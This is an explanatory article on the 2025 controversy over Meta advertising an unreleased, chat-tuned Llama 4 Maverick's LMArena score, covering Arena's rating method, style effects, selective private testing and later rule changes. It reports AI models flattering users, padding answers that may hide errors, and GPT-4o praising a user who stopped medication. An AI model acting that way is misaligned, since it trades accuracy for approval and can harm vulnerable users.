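# Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena: Meta's unreleased chat version and the 2025 benchmark controversy

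## How the leaderboard worked and what Meta entered

Llama 4 Maverick is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, which Meta released on 5 April 2025. Meta advertised it with a score of 1417 on LMArena (now called Arena), a public website that ranks language models by its visitors' votes. That score, which ranked second, came from a version of Maverick tuned for conversation that Meta had not released. When LMArena tested the version people could download, it ranked about 32nd. The dispute that followed was about benchmarks, the standard tests developers and customers use to compare models, and about how clearly a company must say which model it tested.

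Maverick is an open-weight model. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and determine how it answers, and Maverick has 400 billion of them. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access. Meta put Maverick's weights online, so anyone with a large enough server could run the model privately or train it further. For these users, the product is the file they download, although its licence sets conditions, such as requiring products built on Llama to carry its name.

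A name like "Maverick" can refer to more than one set of weights. Developers first train a base model on a huge body of text, then put it through post-training, which shapes how it follows instructions, how long its answers are and what tone it takes. Different post-training produces a different model, even if the family name stays the same. Meta had at least two Mavericks in the spring of 2025. It entered Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental (the experimental version) on LMArena and published the weights of Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct (the released version).

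### From votes to scores

LMArena collects votes through battles, in which a visitor types any prompt and reads two answers side by side, from models labelled only A and B. If the first answers don't settle it, the visitor can continue the conversation for a few turns. They then vote by pressing one of four buttons, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) lists as A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The site reveals which models they were only after the vote.

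*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which describes the site under its original name, explains this design. The site asks people to compare answers rather than grade them because it is hard to hold a crowd of strangers to one grading standard. It sets no questions of its own because a fixed list can leak into training data, and a model that has seen the answers will look better than it is. The drawback of this openness is that nobody checks whether the preferred answer was correct, so a vote records only which answer one person liked more.

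The site then has to turn a great many such votes into one number per model. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for exactly this kind of paired comparison. Each model gets a rating R, its Arena score, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Suppose A leads B by 100 points. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and ten to that power is about 0.56. A should therefore win about 1/1.56, or 64%, of decisive votes. A lead of 200 points gives about 76%, and a lead of 400 gives odds of ten to one. Adding 500 points to every model's rating would change none of these predictions, so a score of 1417 is meaningful only relative to other scores on the same board.

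When some votes are ties, the 64% includes half of them, because the site's 2023 method counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. In 100 battles with 20 ties, a model 100 points ahead should therefore win about 54 and lose about 26, since 54 wins plus half of the 20 ties make 64.

The ratings are the set of numbers that would make the recorded votes most probable (a maximum-likelihood estimate). If there are only two models and A has won 64 battles out of 100, the best-fitting gap is 100 points. With dozens of models, one set of ratings has to fit all the pairs as closely as possible, and two models that have never met still get a predicted result from their records against common opponents. The site collects more votes on matchups whose order is uncertain, so Chiang and colleagues weight each vote to offset how often its pair comes up.

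People often call the result an Elo score, as Meta did, after the rating system for chess players. LMArena started with Elo but switched to Bradley–Terry. LMSYS, the research organisation that ran the site at the time, explained why in the blog post *Chatbot Arena* (2023). Elo adjusts a player's rating after each game, so recent games count more. That makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline, but less sense for a model whose weights never change. The blogger realcwl found that running the same battles through Elo in reverse order produced quite a different ranking. Bradley–Terry ignores the order of the battles and assumes that each model's strength is fixed.

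If a model's strength is assumed to be fixed, two versions of it have to count as two players. In 2023, LMSYS therefore split its single entry for OpenAI's GPT-4 into the March and June versions. The March version was rated 1201 and the June version 1152, a gap at which the March version should win about 57% of the time. LMSYS was unsure of the cause and suggested that a change in the site's users might explain part of it. Still, well over a year before Llama 4, LMSYS had seen that two models sold under one name could get noticeably different ratings.

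Ranks need more careful reading than scores. Each score is an estimate with a margin of error. In the method Chiang and colleagues describe, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose entire margin lies above its own. Models too close to separate can share a rank, and the method is more likely to rank a model too high than too low. The site, now called Arena, has since switched to giving each model a unique rank and the range of ranks it might really hold. Where many models have similar scores, a difference of a few points can move a model several places.

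A high score also doesn't mean that voters were satisfied. Chen and colleagues followed pairs of unchanged models through 1.26 million votes and found that the share of "both are bad" verdicts rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. Through 2024, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat. I think this supports using Arena scores to compare models, but the scores don't show how good any model is on its own.

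### The launch and the small print

Meta announced Llama 4 on a Saturday. In the announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta credited Maverick with "a best-in-class performance to cost ratio" and cited as evidence "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". A few lines later, Meta invited readers to download Maverick that same day. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, repeated the sentence about the score in a launch post that Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, reproduced on his blog.

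The score placed Maverick above OpenAI's GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, The Verge reported in *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). This was a striking result for an open-weight model because it suggested that anyone could download a model close to the best closed ones. Meta also published a chart of the result and disclosed in small type that the Maverick on LMArena was "optimized for conversationality".

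Outside researchers noticed the discrepancy in two ways. Some read the small print, which the news site TechCrunch was the first to report, and others used both models. Nathan Lambert wrote on 7 April in the AI research newsletter Interconnects (*Llama 4*, 2025) that many people had found Maverick behaved drastically differently on LMArena than on the commercial services hosting the download, even when they used the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model) that Meta recommended. The experimental version was chatty and used a lot of emojis, while the released version was much plainer. Lambert preferred the released version, which he called "quite smart", and thought the other one "juvenile".

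Meta's own wording showed that the model on the leaderboard was different from the one it released. Differences between hosts were weak evidence on their own, because new models often run badly for a few days while hosting companies fix their software. Al-Dahle blamed this for the uneven quality that users reported.

LMArena responded two days after the launch, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April. LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". This description is blunter than Meta's "conversationality", because human preference is what LMArena measures. LMArena promised to revise its policies and test the released version. It also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's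 battles, with the prompts, both answers and the votes, so that people could judge what voters had been rewarding.

The released version's result appeared on 11 April. The next day, The Decoder, in *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), confirmed with a screenshot of the leaderboard that the model ranked 32nd. Tech Edition, in *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* (2025), listed GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro among the models above it, most of which had been out for some time.

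The fall from 2nd to 32nd place looks more moderate when the formula is used to convert scores into expected win rates. The released version's rank does not determine its score, but if it scored 1300, 117 points below the experimental version's 1417, it should win about 34% of their decisive battles. At 1250, it should win about 28%. Either would be a clear defeat. The Decoder cautioned that the gaps between models on the board were often marginal, and pointed out that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much more widely used model. The 32nd place is therefore poor evidence that 31 models were more useful than Maverick, but much better evidence that the advertised score did not carry over to the downloadable version, because the same site measured both versions in the same way.

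### Had Meta disclosed enough?

Meta's defenders have a real case, because the announcement called the tested model experimental, the small print mentioned the tuning, and the model's name on the leaderboard ended in "Experimental". The Verge found that the entry did not explicitly break LMArena's rules. Despite its headline, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* agreed that nothing specifically forbade customised versions and that Meta had named the model correctly. LMArena's statement complained about Meta's interpretation of the policy, but LMArena then began rewriting the policy, which suggests that the old text did not plainly rule the entry out.

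Meta's spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, said much the same. "We experiment with all types of custom variants," Gabriel told The Verge, and described the experimental model as a chat-optimised version "that also performs well on LMArena". Gabriel added that Meta had now released its open model and looked forward to seeing what developers would build with it. In the statement, Gabriel did not explain why Meta had advertised one model with another model's score.

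The critics objected that Meta had not released the model it entered. Willison told The Verge that the second place had really impressed him and that he regretted missing the small print. He said the score was "completely worthless" to him because he could not use the model that had earned it. Lambert called the presentation "sneaky" and the results "fake", and thought Meta had slighted the people who build on Llama by keeping back the model at the centre of its marketing.

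Real people cast the votes without knowing whose model they were judging, and nobody has shown that 1417 was a wrong estimate of how the experimental version did, so calling the score "fake" goes too far. Willison's complaint is stronger, especially for an open-weight model. A developer choosing which weights to download wants to know how those weights perform, and a score for different weights is at best a hint.

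The word "experimental" did little to help readers, because it suggests that a model is unfinished, not that it differs from the one on offer. Digital Watch, in *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, reported that many users took the leaderboard entry for the public release. Even someone who read every footnote could learn only that 1417 was not the released version's score. On balance, Meta's disclosure was accurate, but it omitted the number prospective users most needed, the released version's Arena score. Without that score, they couldn't tell from the announcement whether the tuning was worth five points or a hundred.

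Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was more candid about the tuning a few weeks later. In remarks that Willison quoted on 1 May, he called many benchmarks "quite easily gameable" and said that Meta's team had found it "relatively easy" to produce a version of Maverick tuned to rank near the top. He said the released version ranked lower because it had no such tuning. His account suggests that Meta's team could produce a high score more or less on request, rather than as a by-product of work on a better conversationalist, as Gabriel's "also performs well" had implied.

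## Why voters preferred the experimental version

If a top-ranking Maverick was as easy to make as Zuckerberg said, the battles that LMArena published should show how it was done. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter described the method as mock advice for winning on the site. The first step was to praise the user, since nearly all of the experimental version's answers opened with something like "That's a very insightful question!" The commenter also advised answering simple questions with a thousand words or more and adding emojis, needless numbered lists and a "wacky" persona that tells lame jokes. The commenter suspected that the padding also hid mistakes, because a voter who would notice a wrong sum in the first line might miss it in a long block of text.

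Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) checked such impressions more systematically in *Feedback Forensics*. They no longer had access to the experimental version, so they took its published answers, ran the same prompts through the released version, and had another language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) judge which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait. The score for a trait equals the share of pairs in which the experimental version showed more of it, minus the share in which it showed less. The experimental version scored 0.97 for verbosity, which means it gave the wordier answer to about 97% of the prompts or more. It scored 0.96 for bold and italic text and 0.95 for enthusiasm. Anyone who saw both answers to a prompt could nearly always have told the two versions apart by style alone. The experimental version was also somewhat worse at following the output format a prompt asked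 for (−0.14).

### Two battles and a disputed audit

Long, cheerful answers can also be good, so critics looked for battles that the experimental version had won with a clearly bad one. *Personality and Persuasion*, an essay by the business-school professor Ethan Mollick in One Useful Thing, reproduces an example. A visitor asked for "a riddle whose answear is 3.145". The experimental version called this "a very nice challenge" and produced a long, emoji-studded riddle that, in Mollick's judgement, made no sense. The visitor voted for it over Claude 3.5 Sonnet's riddle, which was dull but led to the right number.

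One reader who commented on Mollick's essay defended the voter's choice in this battle, arguing that Claude's riddle stated its own answer, while the long one was overblown but showed some grasp of how riddles work. A question about the video game Fortnite is a clearer example, although the account of it is second-hand. According to TBPN Digest's *Meta's Llama 4 launch sparks open source debate* (2025), Claude answered briefly and correctly, and lost to a wordy, inaccurate answer with emojis.

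Critics picked these battles because the winning answers were bad, so the examples can't show how often bad answers won. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation of models, checked 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. In one, the winning answer equated a 9-inch round cake pan with a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. If the figure is right, the votes are almost useless as a measure of quality, since choosing between two answers by coin toss would produce disagreement about half the time. But Surge AI did not explain how it chose the 500 votes, and it has since launched its own leaderboard.

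Findeis and colleagues got a milder result from a larger sample of 10,000 English conversations that visitors had on the site in mid-2024. On the same scale from −1 to 1, voters favoured more structured formatting (0.17), more verbose answers (0.16) and more factually correct ones (0.11). The correctness figure is probably too low, because pairs in which neither answer is more correct pull the score towards zero. It is also rough, because a language model did the judging here too. Still, it suggests that voters gave some weight to whether an answer was true.

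### Measuring the effect of style

LMArena had been trying to separate manner from content since 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, did it by adding style to the Bradley–Terry calculation behind the Arena scores. For each battle they counted the length of both answers in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and the number of headers, lists and bold elements. They then scaled each difference by the total:

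length difference = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gets about 0.02, while 40 tokens against 20 gets 0.33. The gap is 20 tokens both times, but only the second is large enough for a reader to notice. The differences then enter the prediction alongside the two models' ratings:

log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ₁ × length difference + γ₂ × header difference + …

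Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. The calculation estimates the strengths and the style coefficients (the γs) together from all the battles. If long answers win more often than the strengths of the models that wrote them would predict, γ₁ goes up and the ratings of models that write long answers come down. The adjusted rating estimates how a model would do against opponents that wrote in the same style.

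In April 2025, the month of the Llama 4 dispute, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* by Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emojis and tone to the analysis. They counted the emojis and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort the chatbot's side of each conversation into one of five tones. LMArena's published example of a "very positive" answer, from an unnamed model, opens by calling a trivia question about an actor's dog "very specific and delightful". In the table below, the middle column gives the coefficients, and the last gives their equivalent in Arena points per unit of the normalised feature, calculated with the formula that links ratings to odds.

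| Feature | Coefficient | Approximate Arena points |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.2381 | 41 |
| Headers | 0.0290 | 5 |
| Lists | 0.0201 | 3 |
| Bold text | 0.0135 | 2 |
| Emoji count | −0.0039 | −1 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | −1 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −7 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −4 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 3 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 5 |

Length has the largest coefficient in the regression, more than eight times that of a very positive tone and nearly four times those of headers, lists and bold text combined. Emojis featured heavily in popular accounts of the experimental version and were common in the long, cheerful answers that won. Their coefficient is slightly negative and close to zero, so the regression provides no evidence that they helped.

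Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time in the raw results, but most of that advantage seems to come from stronger models writing more cheerfully. Recent models tend to be both more expressive and better. Between two models, a 64% win rate would mean a gap of about 98 points, but the two tone coefficients differ by only about 9. The difference is still only about 15 points when Chen, Chiang and colleagues leave length and formatting out of the regression.

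Voters did not always prefer cheerful answers. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen, Chiang and colleagues attribute this to prompts such as "Roast me", where the user asks to be insulted. LMArena's example of a very negative answer suggests another explanation, since it is a blunt and correct reply to a nonsense question about moving Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge.

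With style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, the experimental version fell only from second to fifth, The Decoder reported. Its adjusted score was 1307, but the drop from 1417 doesn't measure the effect of style because the two sets of ratings were fitted separately. Adding tone and emojis to the controls also left it below its uncorrected rank, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. Length and formatting therefore explain part of its second place, but even in fifth it ranked far above the released version, which was 32nd.

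The rest could come from aspects of style that LMArena didn't measure, such as jokes and compliments, or from better answers. The regression can't distinguish these explanations because its data are observational, and nobody showed voters long and short forms of the same answer. Li and colleagues point out that a longer answer may win because it explains its reasoning, in which case the correction removes credit for real quality as well as for padding. The correction can also remove too little, because it applies the same coefficient to every model, and the best evidence for that coefficient comes from models whose style varies from battle to battle. The experimental version was nearly always long and enthusiastic, so it is hard to tell from its votes how much its style helped.

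There is also a fair case for counting style, so a vote for the experimental version wasn't necessarily a mistake. Li and colleagues write that people care about how a model says something as well as what it says, and they publish rankings with and without an adjustment for style so that readers can choose. A clear layout makes an answer easier to use, and someone who chats with a model for pleasure may reasonably want it to be fun. In a separate dataset that Findeis and colleagues analysed, experts preferred more verbose answers almost as strongly as non-experts did (0.30 to 0.32, against 0.37).

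### Winning votes, keeping users and agreeing with them

The dispute soon became part of a wider worry about chatbots that flatter people. A developer can train a model to win blind votes, to keep people coming back, or to agree with them, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. The software engineer Sean Goedecke asked why, if voters like long answers full of emojis, the models that write them aren't more widely used. This may be partly because a voter reads only one or two such answers, while a regular user has to put up with many more.

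Zuckerberg made a similar distinction in the remarks that Willison quoted. He said that LMArena was skewed towards uses that are rare in Meta's products, and that Meta preferred to rely on what people say they value and on their "revealed preferences", meaning what their behaviour shows. Revealed preferences are much closer to continued use than blind votes are, so he was not promising to avoid tuning for engagement.

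Sycophancy, meaning agreement with users at the expense of accuracy, is different again. Complimenting someone for requesting a riddle is flattery but not sycophancy in this sense, because the person has expressed no opinion to agree with. Telling someone that their bad plan is good can do more damage. The aims can overlap, however. Goedecke has called sycophancy the first "dark pattern" of language models, comparing it to websites that make subscriptions hard to cancel, because constant validation keeps people talking longer.

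OpenAI ran into the more harmful kind three weeks after the Llama 4 launch. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and users began posting examples of it calling terrible ideas brilliant. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a user who told ChatGPT they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and started restoring the previous version the next day.

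In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It published a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning: the model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy back.

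OpenAI also relied on users' approval when it decided to launch the update. A small number of users had tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It later called the decision to launch "the wrong call".

Several people connected the two episodes. Before the update, Mowshowitz had already read the Maverick battles and wondered, in *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything*, whether people really do prefer sycophancy and "lengthy slop". Mollick's essay, published on 1 May, used both episodes to show how easily a developer can adjust a model's personality. Surge AI, citing the Wall Street Journal, called OpenAI's pursuit of LMArena a major driver of the GPT-4o crisis. It quotes a memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company should be at the top of LMArena. But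 the memo came much too late to explain the update. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* covered it in December 2025, in the week that OpenAI was expected to release GPT-5.2.

The Journal's reporting, which ziyunli excerpts in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, suggests that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a different set of votes. These came from head-to-head comparisons that ChatGPT itself showed to users millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on these choices did little better on internal tests of science and reasoning, and some staff warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. Both episodes therefore involved learning from quick judgements about which answer people like, but there is little evidence that the leaderboard caused both.

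### Do people prefer sycophantic answers?

Later experiments suggest that many people prefer sycophantic AI, although the result depends on how researchers ask the question. In one study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people each had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose which one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic AI got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than other participants to say that their choice had given the most useful advice.

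Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a slightly different result when each person used only one AI. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one instructed to put accuracy first, one with mild and one with strong instructions to validate the user, and one with no added instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer in a first test, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the version with no added instructions 59.6%, and the strongly validating version 8.7%. Then 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, and another 198 used one to get feedback on emails they had written.

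Participants rated the accuracy-first form as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. Neither sycophantic form, however, did significantly better than the plain model, perhaps because the plain model was already quite agreeable. With about 50 people per form in each study, Naveed and Fain could also have missed a small preference. The difference from the 54.6% result may be due to the study design, since people who try several AIs in a row can notice differences that people who use only one cannot. An LMArena battle is a side-by-side comparison, so it may reward flattery more than ordinary use does.

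The evidence of harm varies by setting. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that in personal conflicts, sycophantic advice made people more confident that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. In Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, the form of AI made no significant difference to how often people changed their minds, and the final emails were about equally good in all four groups. The 2025 paper also varied how human-like the AI's style was, separately from how much it agreed. Together, a human-like style and agreement raised people's moral trust in the AI by less than the sum of their separate effects. A chatty manner like the experimental version's is therefore a poor proxy for sycophancy, and results about one may not apply to the other.

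These experiments make it plausible that flattery won the experimental version some votes, but they do not show that Meta trained it for engagement. Zuckerberg spoke of tuning a model to rank highly on LMArena, which is a narrower aim than keeping people in conversation. Mowshowitz thought the model was a clear case of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it, but he left open whether Meta had aimed at the Arena rankings themselves or a similar ranking used in training. Unlike OpenAI, which named the user-feedback signal it had added to GPT-4o's training, Meta has not published the training data or reward signals behind the experimental version, so outsiders can judge only from its answers and the votes.

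## Private testing, selective reporting and the change of rules

LMArena lets developers test unreleased models privately by entering them in battles under code names. According to LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*, the site had hosted more than 300 such tests alongside more than 400 public models. Later in April, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, traced to Meta 27 code-named models tested in the run-up to Llama 4. They argued that developers who test many variants and publish only the best score (selective reporting) end up ranked too high. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, later accepted the paper.

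Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, which sells language models and competes with Meta on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say the study began in 2024, when they noticed that LMArena was showing Cohere's open-weight model Aya Expanse to voters less often than proprietary models. When they asked the organisers why, they learned that some developers were privately testing several variants at once. Their interest in the outcome is a good reason to check each claim against LMArena's reply, though it doesn't make their data wrong.

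### Tracing the code names

The study drew on about two million battles and covered 243 public models from 42 developers. Most of this data could not be used to find private models, because LMArena removes their battles from the data it shares. Singh and colleagues therefore wrote a script that took part in 5,864 battles between January and March 2025. The script asked both models "Who are you?", followed up with an easy question, such as what the capital of England is, and voted for a tie. LMArena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so the script should not have affected the ratings.

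The search found 64 private models whose responses named a maker. On the main leaderboard, Meta had 27, Google 10 and Amazon 7. A smaller search of the vision leaderboard found 16 more from Meta, bringing its total to 43. Singh and colleagues write that Meta tested the 27 in March alone, but their log records one of them, code-named frost, in a battle on 17 February.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" counted 27 unreleased Meta models using a script that asked models who made them, which is a rough method. The attribution of kronus to Meta is based on 73 answers, but that of unicorn-engine-7 is based on one. Some answers were wrong. Several of LMArena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT, and the researchers had to reassign them by hand. The count could also be too low. LMArena says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in the first months of 2025, but the script found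 six. LMArena disputed many of the paper's figures, but not its count of Meta models.

The paper does not link the experimental version to a code name. That version must have been in battles before the launch, since Meta's announcement already gave its score, but the script may have missed it. The strongest candidate is a model called spider. Most of Meta's models answered the identity question with something like "Llama, trained by Meta", but spider's answer was a long paragraph that began "A refreshingly direct question!" and included the phrase "No fluff". That sounds very much like the experimental version, although Meta could have tuned several variants to write this way. The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* says that one provider tested 27 variants "before making one model public at the second position". If this refers to Maverick, Meta published only the score and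 did not release the model that earned it.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a developer enters identical copies of a model whose true strength is 1300, and the luck of the votes makes each copy equally likely to score 1290 or 1310. One copy scores 1300 on average. With two copies, the better score is 1290 only if both are unlucky, which happens a quarter of the time, so the best score averages ¼ × 1290 + ¾ × 1310 = 1305. With five copies, it averages above 1309, although the model is no better.

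Singh and colleagues prove the general rule. If S₁ to S_N are the scores of N equally good variants, and chance affects them at all, then for two or more variants:

E[max(S₁, …, S_N)] > E[S₁]

E stands for the average over many repetitions. The proof uses F(x), the probability that a single score is no higher than x. The best of N independent scores is no higher than x only if all N are, which has probability F(x)^N. This is smaller than F(x) whenever F(x) is strictly between 0 and 1, so the best score tends to be higher than a single score. Adding up the difference F(x) − F(x)^N over all values of x gives the average gain.

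The gain from luck depends on the number of votes. For evenly matched models, the typical error in a score is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues estimate the gain by multiplying this error by √(2 ln N), where N is the number of variants. This gives 17.7 points for 50 identical variants, but the formula is an upper limit and the exact average is nearer 14. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points for the same 50 tests and 3,000 votes, so the two sides' estimates of the gain from luck are close. For 27 variants, the exact calculation gives about 13 points, enough to raise a model's expected win rate against an equal from 50% to 52%.

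Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real leaderboard. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling LMArena they were the same. One scored 1052 (with a margin of error of 21 to 22 points) and the other 1069 (19 to 23 points), and four other models ranked between them. They then entered two variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 (25 to 29 points) and 1059 (18 to 23 points), and nine models ranked between them.

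LMArena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap between them was noise, and complained that the paper had omitted the margins, which the revised version includes. If they are the usual 95% margins, two equally strong models would score at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time, so LMArena is right that the gap between the copies is unremarkable. But nobody had claimed that the copies differed in quality. The test shows that a developer who published only the higher score would gain several places by luck. A 38-point gap would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, which is modest evidence that the two larger variants differed.

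### When one variant really is better

Developers rarely test identical copies. They usually have several candidates with different post-training, and some of these will win more votes than others however long the test runs. For this case, Singh and colleagues add the spread in the variants' true strengths to the noise:

expected gain ≈ √(spread² + noise²) × √(2 ln N)

For 50 variants with a spread of 20 points and 3,000 votes each, they estimate a gain of about 56 points. More votes reduce the noise towards zero but don't change the spread, so nearly all of this gain is permanent.

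Even in its revised version, the paper gives two conflicting figures for a simulation of this kind. A summary box reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while the main text and an appendix report about 50 points from 20. The two can't come from the same simulation, because trying more variants can't lower the expected best score. The 50-point figure is better supported, since the appendix explains the reasoning behind it. LMArena had objected that the original chart was based only on random numbers drawn from a bell curve whose width the researchers had picked. The revised simulation is more realistic because it generates battles and estimates ratings from them, but its result still depends on how different the simulated variants are, which the researchers also chose.

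LMArena also argued that any sizeable gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best one "is a good thing". I think this is right about the score itself. If a variant really wins more votes, its high score is accurate, and Singh and colleagues' word "bias" is misleading. Their objection about fairness still holds, though, because in another of their simulations a developer with weaker models on average outranks a stronger rival by testing several variants while the rival enters only one. "Better" also means better at winning LMArena's votes, which may partly mean giving longer and more cheerful answers.

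Votes collected after a variant is chosen separate luck from real differences. If the variant's score is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 votes from new battles should reduce the error to about 5.5 points on average, because the new votes were not part of the selection. With many more votes the error nearly disappears, while a variant that won because voters like it will keep its lead.

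Neither kind of gain helps a buyer who can't get the winning variant. Suppose 13 of the experimental version's 1417 points were luck, and fresh votes would have lowered its score to 1404. Someone who downloaded Maverick would still have had a different model, which ranked 32nd. LMArena defends private testing as a way for companies to "experiment and learn about what to release publicly", but Meta did not release the version that had done well.

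### Who could test, and who got the data

Singh and colleagues said LMArena had an unstated policy of letting a few preferred companies test several variants privately. LMArena replied that any developer could enter as many variants as LMArena's systems had room for, that large labs entered more because they built more, and that Cohere had run two to three times as many tests as xAI or OpenAI. The script found no private models from universities, but it found none from Anthropic either, so a developer's absence is weak evidence that LMArena had shut it out. The more convincing complaint is that Cohere learned about testing several variants only by asking.

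Private tests also give developers data, since they see the prompts that visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%. LMArena objected to the paper's figure of 8.8% for open models and put their share of the leaderboard at 40.9%. Much of this dispute is about which models count as open. The revised paper gives 8.9% to fully open-source models and 29.7% to open-weight ones such as Llama, a total of 38.6%.

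To measure the effect of training on LMArena data, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model, with none, 30% or 70% of the training examples coming from LMArena battles. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B was 23.5% with no LMArena data, 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Scores did not improve on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively.

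The paper describes the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a 112% gain. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has fixed questions and no human voters, so the gain is weak evidence about Arena scores. Singh and colleagues had defended using it by noting that its rankings correlate 98.6% with those from human votes. That correlation may not hold for a model trained on Arena data, since the model could learn to give answers that GPT-4o rates more highly than people do. The experiment makes it plausible that training on Arena data improves a model's leaderboard score, but doesn't show by how much.

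### The rules before and after Maverick

LMArena was right that private testing was no secret. LMSYS (2024) published its policy on 1 March 2024, more than a year before the dispute. As updated that May, the policy let developers enter unreleased models anonymously. The site kept a model in battles until its rating settled "or until the model provider withdraws it", then sent the developer the rating and up to 20% of the votes, and removed the model. It was therefore public knowledge that developers could withdraw a model that did badly. The policy did not mention testing several variants side by side, and LMArena tacitly admitted this gap when it promised to add explicit permission.

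The same policy limited the public leaderboard to models that outsiders could use, through open weights, a public API (a connection for other companies' software) or a service such as a chatbot. In its reply to the paper, LMArena said it had always published results only for publicly available models. heise online was right that no rule specifically banned customised versions, but the experimental version seems not to have met this more basic condition. Meta may have assumed that releasing one version of Maverick satisfied the condition for both. LMArena decides what to list, so it should also have caught the problem.

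LMArena had promised new rules in the April statement that Willison reproduced. The version in force that summer, the *Chatbot Arena Policy*, allowed all developers to test multiple variants. In it, LMArena also promised a public list of retired models from 15 June 2025 and the release of all the votes behind the leaderboard from 1 July. The policy did not yet expressly require a privately tested model to match the one the developer later released.

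LMArena had also told Singh and colleagues that it would mark a model's score "provisional" if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, and would keep the label until the released model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site introduced the label on 18 September 2025 under the name "preliminary". The final rule applies to any model tested anonymously before its release, however many models the developer tested, and replaces the 2,000-vote threshold with "enough" fresh votes.

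The rule most relevant to the Maverick case was in place by 30 April 2026, the date of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. A developer may list a model's score on the leaderboard up to two weeks before the model's general release, but only if it first confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the entry until it can test the public model. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the Arena policy in force in late October 2026, keeps this rule and requires the release to be global. It also drops a line that had let developers choose a system prompt for the test.

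Singh and colleagues had made five proposals of their own, and Arena has taken up the less restrictive ones.

| Proposal | Arena's policy in late October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those from private tests | Not adopted. Developers see private results first and can withdraw a model, but can't stop a test of a public one |
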